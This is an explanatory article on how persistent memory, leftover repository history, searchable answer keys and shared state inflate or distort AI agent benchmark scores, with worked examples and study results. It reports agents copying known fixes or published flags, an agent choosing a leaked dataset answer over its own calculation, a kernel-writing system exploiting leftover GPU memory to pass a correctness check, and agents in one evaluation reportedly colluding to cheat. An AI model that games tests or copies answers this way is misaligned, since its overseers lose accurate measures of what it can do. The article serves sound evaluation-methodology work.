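# Benchmark contamination through persistent memory and shared state in AI agent evaluations

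## What does it mean for one evaluation episode to leak into another?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor, to complete tasks over many steps. Companies, universities and governments measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The main result is usually the share of tasks the agent solved. Readers tend to treat it as an estimate of how well the model does the first time it attempts a task of that kind.

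This reading of the score depends on every task starting fresh. An agent writes files, changes databases and sometimes keeps notes, and any of these can carry over into the next task. The answer to a task may also be accessible to the agent before the task begins. In both cases, the score partly reflects information the evaluator did not intend to provide, and the percentage alone does not show how much that information affected it.

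### The parts of an agent benchmark

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines most of the parts of an evaluation. A task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success. An episode, which the guide calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task. The agent consists of a model, which reads and produces text, and a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and carries out the actions it requests. The environment is everything those actions can touch, including files, running programs, databases and perhaps the internet. A grader then scores the result. For a flight-booking agent, the result is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight.

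SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source Python software, is a typical case. For each task, the evaluator sets up a copy of the code from before the bug fix. The harness passes the bug report to the model, the model outputs requests to open files or run commands, and the harness executes each request and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a change or uses up its budget. The grader then runs the project's tests and records a success only if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass. Evaluators often make several passes through the whole set of tasks, called runs, because a model's output varies between attempts.

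A reset between episodes returns the environment and the agent's memory to a specified starting state. The two have to be reset separately, because rebuilding the code does not clear a notes file that the harness keeps on another disk, and wiping the notes does not restore a database that all episodes share. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that developers usually build and evaluate agents assuming that when an episode ends, the agent discards everything it learned. Persistent state is anything outside the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) that survives an episode and can affect a later one.

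Complete resets also prevent the outcome of one episode from influencing the next, so the evaluator can calculate a benchmark score's margin of error from the number of episodes. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for each attempt partly for this reason. Leftover files, cached data or exhausted computing resources can make many episodes fail together, and their results are then no longer independent evidence about the agent.

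Even with perfect resets, a score depends on more than the model. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups. *PAST-Bench* (2026), which grades sequences of related episodes, argues that ordinary agent benchmarks combine the effects of the model's capability, its prompts, its rules for using tools and any experience retained in memory in a single score.

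### Training contamination, evaluation-time contamination and carryover

Training contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer that the evaluator expected it to work out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of exposure. The training data may contain the test item itself, the documents used to write it, news of an event the model is supposed to predict, or so many items of the same pattern that a new one needs little reasoning. Keeping the test set private prevents only the first kind.

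Evaluation-time contamination occurs when an agent gains access during a test to information that the test was meant to withhold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the main form solution contamination, which it defines as solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting that the evaluation imitates. For example, an agent that finds a bug's later fix in its test environment has solved a different problem from a programmer who had to fix the bug before that fix existed. This can happen even with a benchmark released after the model finished training, because the agent only needs to find the answer during the test, online or in a stray file. CAISI has found agents doing this in its own logs.

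CAISI's definition does not include motive. NIST's *Background*, a companion page to the definition, states that the evaluator's intent determines whether a measurement is valid, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood about the rules. The definition also excludes cases where the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scorer to get a high score without doing the intended task, which Hamin and Edelman call "grader gaming" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the agent changed what it knows about the answer or what the scorer does with an answer already fixed.

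Carryover is the effect of an earlier episode on the result of a later one. Anthropic saw it in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from previous attempts. The useful information came from running the tests, not from an answer someone had put into the benchmark.

Existing taxonomies clearly separate leakage in training from leakage during testing, but they distinguish less clearly between carryover from earlier episodes and answers that were present from the start. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, distinguishes internal leakage, which the model memorised in training, from external leakage, which it picks up during the test. Angulo and colleagues likewise group together everything acquired during a test, including files left in the test container, regardless of who created them. The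 origin matters for the remedy because a benchmark's maintainers can delete a stray solution file once for every user, whereas carryover can arise again in each run, depending on which tasks the agent has already encountered.

Carryover is also broader than contamination. An earlier episode may leave behind a complete answer, but it may also leave a general technique, a wrong guess or a full disk. Whether a useful note counts as contamination depends on both halves of CAISI's definition. If an evaluation imitates a contractor seeing a company's code for the first time, notes from a previous attempt at the same bug meet both halves of the definition. If it imitates an assistant who has worked at the company for a year, notes on similar past jobs belong to the setting, and the evaluator has to decide whether such memory is part of the ability being tested.

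Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, which covers agents that build machine-learning models for competitions on the website Kaggle. They argue that gathering experience over a sequence of tasks is not leakage by itself, because human practitioners do the same. It becomes a problem when an agent attempts a task after seeing a later task that the earlier one influenced. For example, the second of two Kaggle contests for mathematical AI built on the first, and one of its gold-medal entries reused code from the first contest's winning solution. An agent that studied the second contest before attempting the first could learn part of the solution, even if its developers had excluded the first contest by name. Such concerns are among the reasons the leaderboard of MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions,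 has paused new submissions.

These distinctions are hard to apply to real evaluations. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside readers to code published evaluations for contamination controls. Even after a clarification, the readers disagreed 18 times about the category of answers acquired during the test, and ten of those disagreements were about whether the category applied at all. Of the 21 documents in which the tested system had some channel to outside information, one reported its controls in full. The level of agreement between two readers is weak evidence about the category itself, but it suggests that evaluators need to record which channels were open before anyone can judge a score.

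### Where institutional memory sits

Institutional memory is information from earlier episodes that is stored outside the model's weights and that later agents or episodes can use. Even when a model starts each episode with an empty context, it may still receive a lot of this information through the software around it.

| Place | What can build up there |
|---|---|
| Agent notes | Solutions, lessons and mistakes that the agent writes down for later use |
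| Retrieval indexes | Past transcripts and documents that the harness searches and inserts into the prompt |
| Shared disks | Output files, half-finished code, logs and version histories |
| Databases | Records that earlier episodes created, altered or deleted |
| Caches | Saved web pages, tool results and intermediate computations |
| Prompts and tools | Instructions and helper programs that developers tuned on the same tasks |

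Ding and colleagues would add items that few people call memory, such as login credentials, permissions and lists of unfinished work. Any of these can change what an agent can do in a later episode. For instance, a login that an agent obtained in one episode may give the next agent access to a system it would otherwise have had to get into by itself.

How stored text reaches the model also affects what an evaluator can see in a transcript. Jin and colleagues describe two common designs. In one, the harness shows the model only the names and short descriptions of stored "skills", and the model opens the full text of a skill when it sees a use for it. In the other, the harness puts a whole "playbook" in the prompt at the start. An evaluator can see when an agent opened a skill, but there is no comparable step to look for with a playbook.

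Leakage through prompts and tools is the easiest kind to overlook, because the information passes through people. A developer runs the benchmark, reads the failures, rewrites the instructions and runs it again. The second run benefits from the first, even if every file is new and every database is clean. Statisticians call this repeated use of a holdout, a set of test data kept back for a final check. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem with a task whose correct labels are coin flips. No legitimate method has an expected accuracy above 50% on this task, so any score consistently above that comes from fitting the particular labels in the public test. This can happen by reading the labels or by repeatedly adjusting predictions against the score, which carries information about the labels even if nobody looks at them.

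A large gain from memory is weak evidence of copying, because stored knowledge can help an agent a lot without containing any answers. Jin and colleagues gathered advice from 148 past competitions, screened so that none could have been influenced by the 12 competitions in the test. An agent given this advice had a normalised score 123.9% higher than the same agent without it. The advice came from human competitors' solutions, not from earlier episodes, but the agent received it as text in its context, just as it would receive its own notes.

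Memory can also do harm. Ding and colleagues describe old entries that override fresh observations because nothing marks them as out of date, and summaries that drop a name or date a later action needs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tested the effect of bad memory on four tasks. It moved key requirements from the instructions into the agent's persistent memory, then added irrelevant entries, plausible but wrong rules, or contradictory versions of the same facts. All three changes lowered the score, and the wrong or contradictory entries lowered it more. The size of the drop means little because the test covered only four tasks and one model. The researchers also wrote the bad entries themselves, so the test does not measure how often agents produce such entries on their own.

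### A worked example

Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks, made from five task templates. A template is a pattern from which the benchmark's authors produce similar tasks by changing names or values, and here each template yields two. Without memory, the agent solves any task with probability 0.4. Now let it store its solutions. If it solved the first task of a pair, it solves the second with probability 0.9. If it failed the first, it has nothing useful to store, and its chance on the second stays at 0.4. (All these numbers are invented.)

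The expected score on second tasks is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

First tasks still stand at 0.40, so the benchmark average rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The model has not changed at all.

| Result on a pair | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Solves both tasks | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Solves only the first | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Solves only the second | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Solves neither | 0.36 | 0.36 |

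As the last row shows, the agent fails both tasks of a pair 36% of the time with or without memory, so it solves at least one task in 64% of templates either way. The whole ten-point gain comes from pairs in which it solved the first task and would otherwise have failed the second. Memory therefore doesn't increase the number of kinds of problem the agent can handle.

The gain also depends on how well the model performs without memory. If p is the success rate without memory and r is the success rate after a stored solution, the benchmark average rises by p(r − p)/2. With r at 0.9, a weak model with p = 0.1 and a strong model with p = 0.8 both gain 4 points, the first because it seldom has a solution to store and the second because it hardly needs one. A model in the middle, with p = 0.4, gains 10 points. Its lead over the weak model therefore grows from 30 points to 36, and its distance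 from the strong model shrinks from 40 to 34.

Leakage also widens the margin of error. Ten independent results with these success rates would give the benchmark average a standard deviation of about 0.15. Because the two results in a pair now tend to agree, the standard deviation is about 0.19, and an evaluator who uses the usual formula, which assumes independence, will be too confident in the score.

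Here, only memory differs, by design. In real sequences, other things can differ too. Later tasks may be easier, and *PAST-Bench* warns that a genuine gain on later tasks does not necessarily come from the memory mechanism that developers credit for it.

Carryover can also leave the benchmark average almost unchanged. Suppose, in the same example, that after a failure the agent stores its wrong approach, reuses it, and solves the second task with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. The success rate on second tasks is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the benchmark average is 0.41. An evaluator who compared 0.41 with the original 0.40 would probably conclude that memory made no difference, even though it raised the chance of solving the second task by 50 percentage points after a success and lowered it by 30 after a failure.

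## How do answers stored in the environment or online inflate scores?

On many benchmarks, an agent can find the answer in its first episode, without carryover from an earlier one, because the answer is older than the benchmark. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified already have public fixes, and some security benchmarks reuse competition puzzles whose solutions competitors have published.

### Answers inside the test environment

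Returning a project's files to their state before a bug fix does not delete later entries from the git history, so if the evaluator copied the project and its history after the fix, the copy may still contain the fix. After other users reported agents reading such entries on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI searched its own logs. It found some episodes in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 viewed later changes, but none in which the model viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on. In one episode, the model found a later change to the tests for the behaviour it was repairing. Such a change can reveal what a correct fix has to do.

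CAISI found a more direct leak in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a system or analysing files. One task's configuration file contained the flag by mistake, and agents discovered it. CAISI does not report how often this happened or how it affected the score.

CAISI reports counts only for solutions that agents found online. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it identified three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task using a published flag or walkthrough, and one in which OpenAI's older model o3 did. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt at each, o3 twice read a newer version of the code and used it in a successful solution. CAISI found no such successes for the other models it checked.

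Two cases in 498 are 0.4% of the tasks, which would rarely change a comparison between models. The Cybench counts do not give a comparable rate, because the number of attempts per task varied between models. All these figures are best read as minimum counts, because CAISI confirmed each reported case by hand but warns that its automated search of the transcripts may have missed others. The logs also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later models have retrieved known fixes far more often.

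OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that also draws its tasks from the history of real projects. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw as SWE-bench Verified. Its original set-up returned the files to the right date but left the full history visible to the agent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

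Poolside, a company that develops coding models, was training its Laguna M.1 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro "leapt 20%" over one weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, and the team traced the increase to leftover repository history in the task environments.

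The 20% could be percentage points or a relative increase, because Adams and colleagues do not give the starting score. The run would have started at about 44% in the first case and about 53% in the second. They also give no score for the same model after the repair, so the jump shows that the leak affected the score but not by how much.

Two other studies measured the inflation by running the same models with and without the leaked later history. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on SWE-bench Pro. Without the leaked history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 3 and 4 points, and other models' scores barely changed.

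*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) covers 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages. The code that built the environments had removed later changes from Python projects but not from the rest. After the researchers removed them from every project, none of the eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The researchers ran each condition only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the smaller changes, such as Qwen's loss of six tasks. It is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's loss of 24 tasks.

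### How much of a copied answer the agent needed

Most agents that can read the history can also reach the web, where the same fix is often public. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the combined effect for Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. In the stricter of his two set-ups, the agent saw a repository with no past or future history and could go online only to download software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

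Jain also had a model review all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts in the ordinary set-up. The model classified 63% of the successes as cases where the agent had retrieved the known fix. These copied solutions covered about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed both routes. If the restrictions stopped all copying and did not lower the score in any other way, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three out of four of those tasks without copying. The share of copied solutions is therefore a poor estimate of inflation, because agents also copy answers they could have worked out.

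The effect on comparisons between models can still be large. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model (effort setting) | Ordinary set-up | Restricted set-up | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

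Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in the ordinary set-up, but the restrictions reduce that lead to 1.6 points. GPT-5.4 leads Composer 2.5 by 3.6 points in the restricted set-up, although the two look equal in the ordinary one.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, although the study found the largest SWE-bench Pro gap for Cursor's own model. Jain's environments also date from before the SWE-bench team removed future commit history, so part of the gap comes from a leak that current versions may no longer have.

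Jain's results for Opus 4.6 conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues. He found a gap of less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro after restricting both history and web access, while they found almost 7 points after removing history alone. Prompting may explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls per task, and Jain reports that a model tried to find the known fix more often when he told it to keep working without stopping. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the inflation depends on the harness as well as the benchmark and the model, so an evaluator cannot correct a published score by subtracting a gap that someone else measured.

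An environment can also reveal that an answer exists without containing it. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using a program already installed in the test environment. The installed version was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

### How a web search reaches the answer key

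Question-answering benchmarks have no repository to search, but their answer keys are often online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, describe how an answer key can end up in an agent's context:

1. A benchmark's developers publish the questions and answers on a site such as Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. They may require users to request access.
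2. A user with access uploads a second copy that anyone can open.
3. A search engine adds the open copy to its index.
4. The agent searches for the question, and the search engine returns the copy.
5. The harness inserts the page into the model's context, and the model can adopt the listed answer.

In one example, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, saw that it differed from the one in a copied dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer instead. Benchmark developers often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI companies filter the benchmark out of their training data. Some people who uploaded copies had removed the string.

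Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's search returned a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. The study's headline figure of roughly 3% is therefore close to the HLE rate but overstates the SimpleQA rate.

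The rates may also be specific to Perplexity's search engine. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools could not read the dataset pages.

To test whether the copies caused correct answers, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, blocking the site lowered the overall HLE score by about half a point, since only 3.4% of the questions were involved. Half a point can matter near the top of a leaderboard, but it explains very little of the gain from search on HLE. Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled with web access.

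Other sites may hold answers too. In a further test, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, which should exclude later copies on any site. HLE and SimpleQA scores were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. However, some web pages lack the dates the filter relies on, and the filter removes useful newer pages that contain no benchmark material, so the drop in scores doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from leaked answers.

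### Three levels of exposure

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage, because an agent can find a web address with a benchmark's name in it without seeing an answer. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include a link that appears to lead to benchmark material. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the correct answer.

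They detected metadata leakage by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and question-context leakage by measuring how much of the question's text appeared on the page. They used a language model to judge whether a page gave the answer. On a sample of 160 questions labelled by people, every explicit leak the model flagged was real, but it missed about one in six explicit leaks.

In most of the experiments, the researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect, on six medical and scientific benchmarks. HLE-149 contains 149 carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

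| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions without metadata leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 91.28% | 92.78% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.86% | 94.24% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 87.34% | 90.24% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 40.61% | 37.64% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 24.83% | 20.78% |
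| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 76.17% | 74.38% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from HLE-149, where accuracy was 24.83% overall and 20.78% on questions without metadata leakage. This difference measures inflation only if both groups of questions are equally hard, which the researchers say they assume.

Their own results give reasons to doubt it. On HLE-149 the agent saw an explicit answer for only three questions, which can raise the score by at most 2 points. The rest of the gap must come from weaker forms of exposure, differences in difficulty or chance, which is a serious possibility with 149 questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same calculation implies that leakage lowered the scores by 1.5 and 2.9 points. More plausibly, harder questions lead to longer searches, which return more links of every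 kind. The patterns for metadata leakage also include words as general as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test could count as leakage.

Explicit answers had a much clearer effect on accuracy than question-context leakage, which had no consistent effect. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases at the step where it found an explicit answer and in 90% one step later. The increase is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

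The 4% figure is not an upper limit either. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with explicit leaks, compared with 72.5% of the whole benchmark without web search. If it would have answered the leaked questions at the same 72.5% rate without the leaks, they added about 5 points to the benchmark score. The true figure is lower if the agent would have found some of those answers in ordinary medical sources anyway.

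Frequent exposure to leaked answers can also have almost no effect on scores when a benchmark is easy for the agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers cannot have added much.

The same study shows that using a restricted search engine does not necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which relies more on curated sources, had no leaks on the MedQA sample. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the PubMed database that Valyu searches, the study reports a leakage rate of 78% in the main text and 65% in the appendix. Exposure depends on how much the agent's sources overlap with the material from which the questions were written.

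### What a fall after blocking can show

To test whether a source inflates scores, an evaluator can block it, repeat the test and attribute the difference to the source. Han and colleagues repeated the same questions, which avoids comparing questions of unequal difficulty. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research did worse on questions with a Hugging Face hit when the researchers blocked the site. Comparing those questions with the others would not have shown this effect, because accuracy was no higher on the questions with hits. The 15% fall applies only to questions for which the agents had found a copy, and those may not resemble the rest of a benchmark.

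Blocking a site can also take away sources that an honest solver would use. When Poolside tried to block GitHub, which hosts many of its benchmark projects, Adams and colleagues found that the test set-up needed GitHub to install software. Agents also had good reasons to read the code of other projects that a task depended on. Poolside considered blocking the whole web but decided against it because some tasks require downloads and searching for context is part of what it wants to measure.

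*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) barred agents from fetching web pages, even though some bug reports link to pages or images that help explain the problem. The researchers also barred agents from inspecting the repository's history. Where they could not switch this ability off, they counted a successful episode as a failure if the agent had used one of two history commands. This penalises an agent that looked only at harmless old changes, so the score may be too low.

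Copying is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary research. In one case in *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found a task's published solution and copied it into the project. In another, the same model consulted code from the plotting library Matplotlib while building a feature the benchmark's developers had newly specified. Blocking all web access would prevent both, but only copying the solution replaces the work the task was meant to test. Adams and colleagues describe a similar case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent found a program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. They argue that recognising a similar, solved problem is an important engineering skill.

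For these reasons, the drop in scores after a block can overstate how much leaked answers helped. It can also understate their effect, because blocks are often incomplete. After Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked for reference solutions in web archives and software package collections, and sometimes found them. The Center for AI Safety isolates the history and blocks GitHub in its version of SWE-bench Pro, but cautions that these fixes may not cover everything.

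Even if an environment blocks access to stored and online answers, a model's score may still include answers it remembers from training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers asked models about SWE-bench Verified tasks before giving them access to the code, and human experts compared the responses with hidden reference material. Every model showed clear signs of prior exposure to more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or details of the tests for more than 18%.

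### When search fails, the agent behaves differently

A fall in score after a source is blocked can also mislead evaluators, because the agent may have lost much more than the information in that source. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows this using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. The study counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

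The model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with full web search. In the third condition, the agent could search a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer, leaving irrelevant and misleadingly similar documents. MiniMax M2.5 then solved 8.0%. The other five models in this comparison also did worse with the reduced library than without tools, and the average for all six fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

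Missing information cannot explain why a model scores lower than it does with no tools, because it still has everything it learned in training. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and abandon correct guesses when they find no support. They found that more than half of the search queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier search results.

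The instructions may also have contributed. The no-tools prompt told the model to commit to its best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation that cross-checked several sources. A model that follows these instructions would guess more readily without tools, and four attempts give its guesses more chances to be right. The full-search and reduced-library conditions also used different collections of documents. The three scores for MiniMax M2.5 therefore do not isolate the effect of the missing evidence. Isolating it would require using the same prompt and the same library with and without the supporting documents.

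Blocking a source can lower an agent's score even when the agent didn't need that source. For example, an agent that would have answered correctly from memory might search first, find the source blocked and change its answer. An evaluator can check for this by adding a condition with no search, as Han and colleagues did for their full benchmarks.

New questions can reduce leakage without blocking anything. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, the models' average scores per attempt were 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30% of the questions on each benchmark, which suggests that the new ones are not much harder for people.

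The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 going from 9 points behind MiniMax M2.5 on BrowseComp to almost 10 points ahead on the new questions. The researchers attribute this to the models no longer being able to rely on remembered knowledge. But the new questions and their answers have also had less time to spread across the web, so the comparison cannot separate what the models remembered from what they might have copied from the web during the older test.

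## What goes wrong when test runs share files, databases or memory?

Data left over from earlier episodes can raise or lower the score even if every agent behaves as the evaluator wanted. Agents create this data during the evaluation, whereas published fixes and answer keys exist before it begins.

### How leftovers change the next task

The effect depends on what an earlier run leaves behind. A leftover file may contain a finished script that the next agent only has to run. If an agent alters a database record, the correct answer to a later question about that record may change, but the grader still checks for the old one. A cache, which keeps copies of earlier results to save time, may return an outdated web page. An agent that has submitted a form correctly may then see no sign of the submission and repeat it. If agents share a memory store, the harness may insert one agent's note into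 another's prompt, even though their tasks have different requirements.

Web benchmarks are especially vulnerable because many of their tasks change a website. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Suppose one task is to change a user's biography to a given sentence, and the grader checks only the text on the profile page. If an earlier attempt made the change and nobody restored the site, the next agent passes without doing anything. Leftover changes can also make a task impossible. If one agent deletes a product from the shop and the next task is to change that product's price, no agent can succeed, and the grader records an ordinary failure.

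Both examples are hypothetical, but the tools for running these benchmarks have to deal with the problem. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes software that restores WebArena's sites before each new agent starts the benchmark, which undoes changes such as an edited biography. Within one agent's run, the software instead relies on a list of which tasks have to come first so that one does not spoil another. This helps only if the list is complete, and the sites still change during the run. It is also slow, because only two to four WebArena tasks can run at once, compared with up to 20 on a laptop for other benchmarks.

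*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, used two reset schedules. For WebArena, the researchers ran the agent through three rounds of the same 108 tasks and restored the sites between rounds so that changes from one round would not carry into the next. Changes could still carry over between tasks within a round, which included four tasks from each template. For MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, they reset the device to its starting state before every task.

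State can also carry over through automatic retries. The software that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe restarts failed tasks up to three times because servers often stop responding. If an agent placed an order just before such a failure, the order may still exist when the second attempt begins.

Resets between episodes do not stop agents that run at the same time from affecting each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Mother Jones reports that they worked together to cheat on the tests. Their episodes were not independent, so an evaluator cannot treat the results as 1,200 separate measurements of what one agent can do.

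### A leftover answer in a graphics card's memory

State can also persist below the level of files. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Each kernel had to produce the same output as a reference program, and Sakana claimed that many did so 10 to 100 times faster.

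Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed the problem.

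Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite Sakana's paper for a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluation code ran the reference program first and left its output in the graphics card's memory. The kernel under test could then read that output and return it instead of calculating the answer.

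This leftover came from the grader's own work, not from an earlier episode, so it was evaluation-time contamination but not carryover. A new disk and a clean database would not have removed it. Neither Sakana, in its statement, nor Zhu and colleagues report how many kernels benefited. Zhu and colleagues did find that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points, though they attribute this to a different flaw in the tests, which varied the inputs' values but not their shape or memory layout.

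### When one user's rule gives another user a wrong answer

The most detailed measurements of harm from shared state come from agents that serve several people. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study what they call unintentional cross-user contamination. One user gives the agent a rule that is reasonable for that user's purpose, and the agent stores it and later applies it to someone else's request, producing a wrong result.

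In one of their examples, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. A later user asks the same question and means the last calendar year. The correct answer is 0, but the agent applies the first user's definition and answers 2.

The experiment compared the agent's behaviour with and without one added interaction:

1. The researchers selected tasks that the agent completed correctly without the added interaction.
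2. They wrote an interaction in which an earlier user introduced a rule, and stored it in the shared state.
3. They gave the agent a related task from a later user.
4. They counted the attempt as contaminated if the added interaction had changed the result.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such rules, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

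The researchers tested two systems that share state in different ways. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital databases. It keeps a memory bank of earlier questions, background knowledge and solution code, and retrieves similar entries to use as examples. They tested it on two medical datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, keeps the whole conversation history visible to the agent across users. Its tasks take place in a simulated Slack workspace.

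The rules caused three types of contamination:

- **Semantic contamination** changes what the agent takes a request to mean. In the Slack tests, one user established that the "general" channel was only for official announcements. When a later user asked for a survey in the channel with the most members, which was "general", the agent posted it in a different one.
- **Transformation contamination** changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the exact number received "nonzero".
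- **Procedural contamination** changes the method. One user asked for the most frequent procedures with each patient counted only once, and the agent used the same method for a later user who wanted every occurrence counted.

Between 57% and 71% of the later attempts were contaminated, depending on the dataset. The researchers then tested having GPT-4o rewrite each interaction before it entered the shared state, to remove rules that applied only to the original user. If GPT-4o could not do this safely, it stored nothing. The table shows the percentage of contaminated attempts before and after they added this step.

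| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (memory bank) | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
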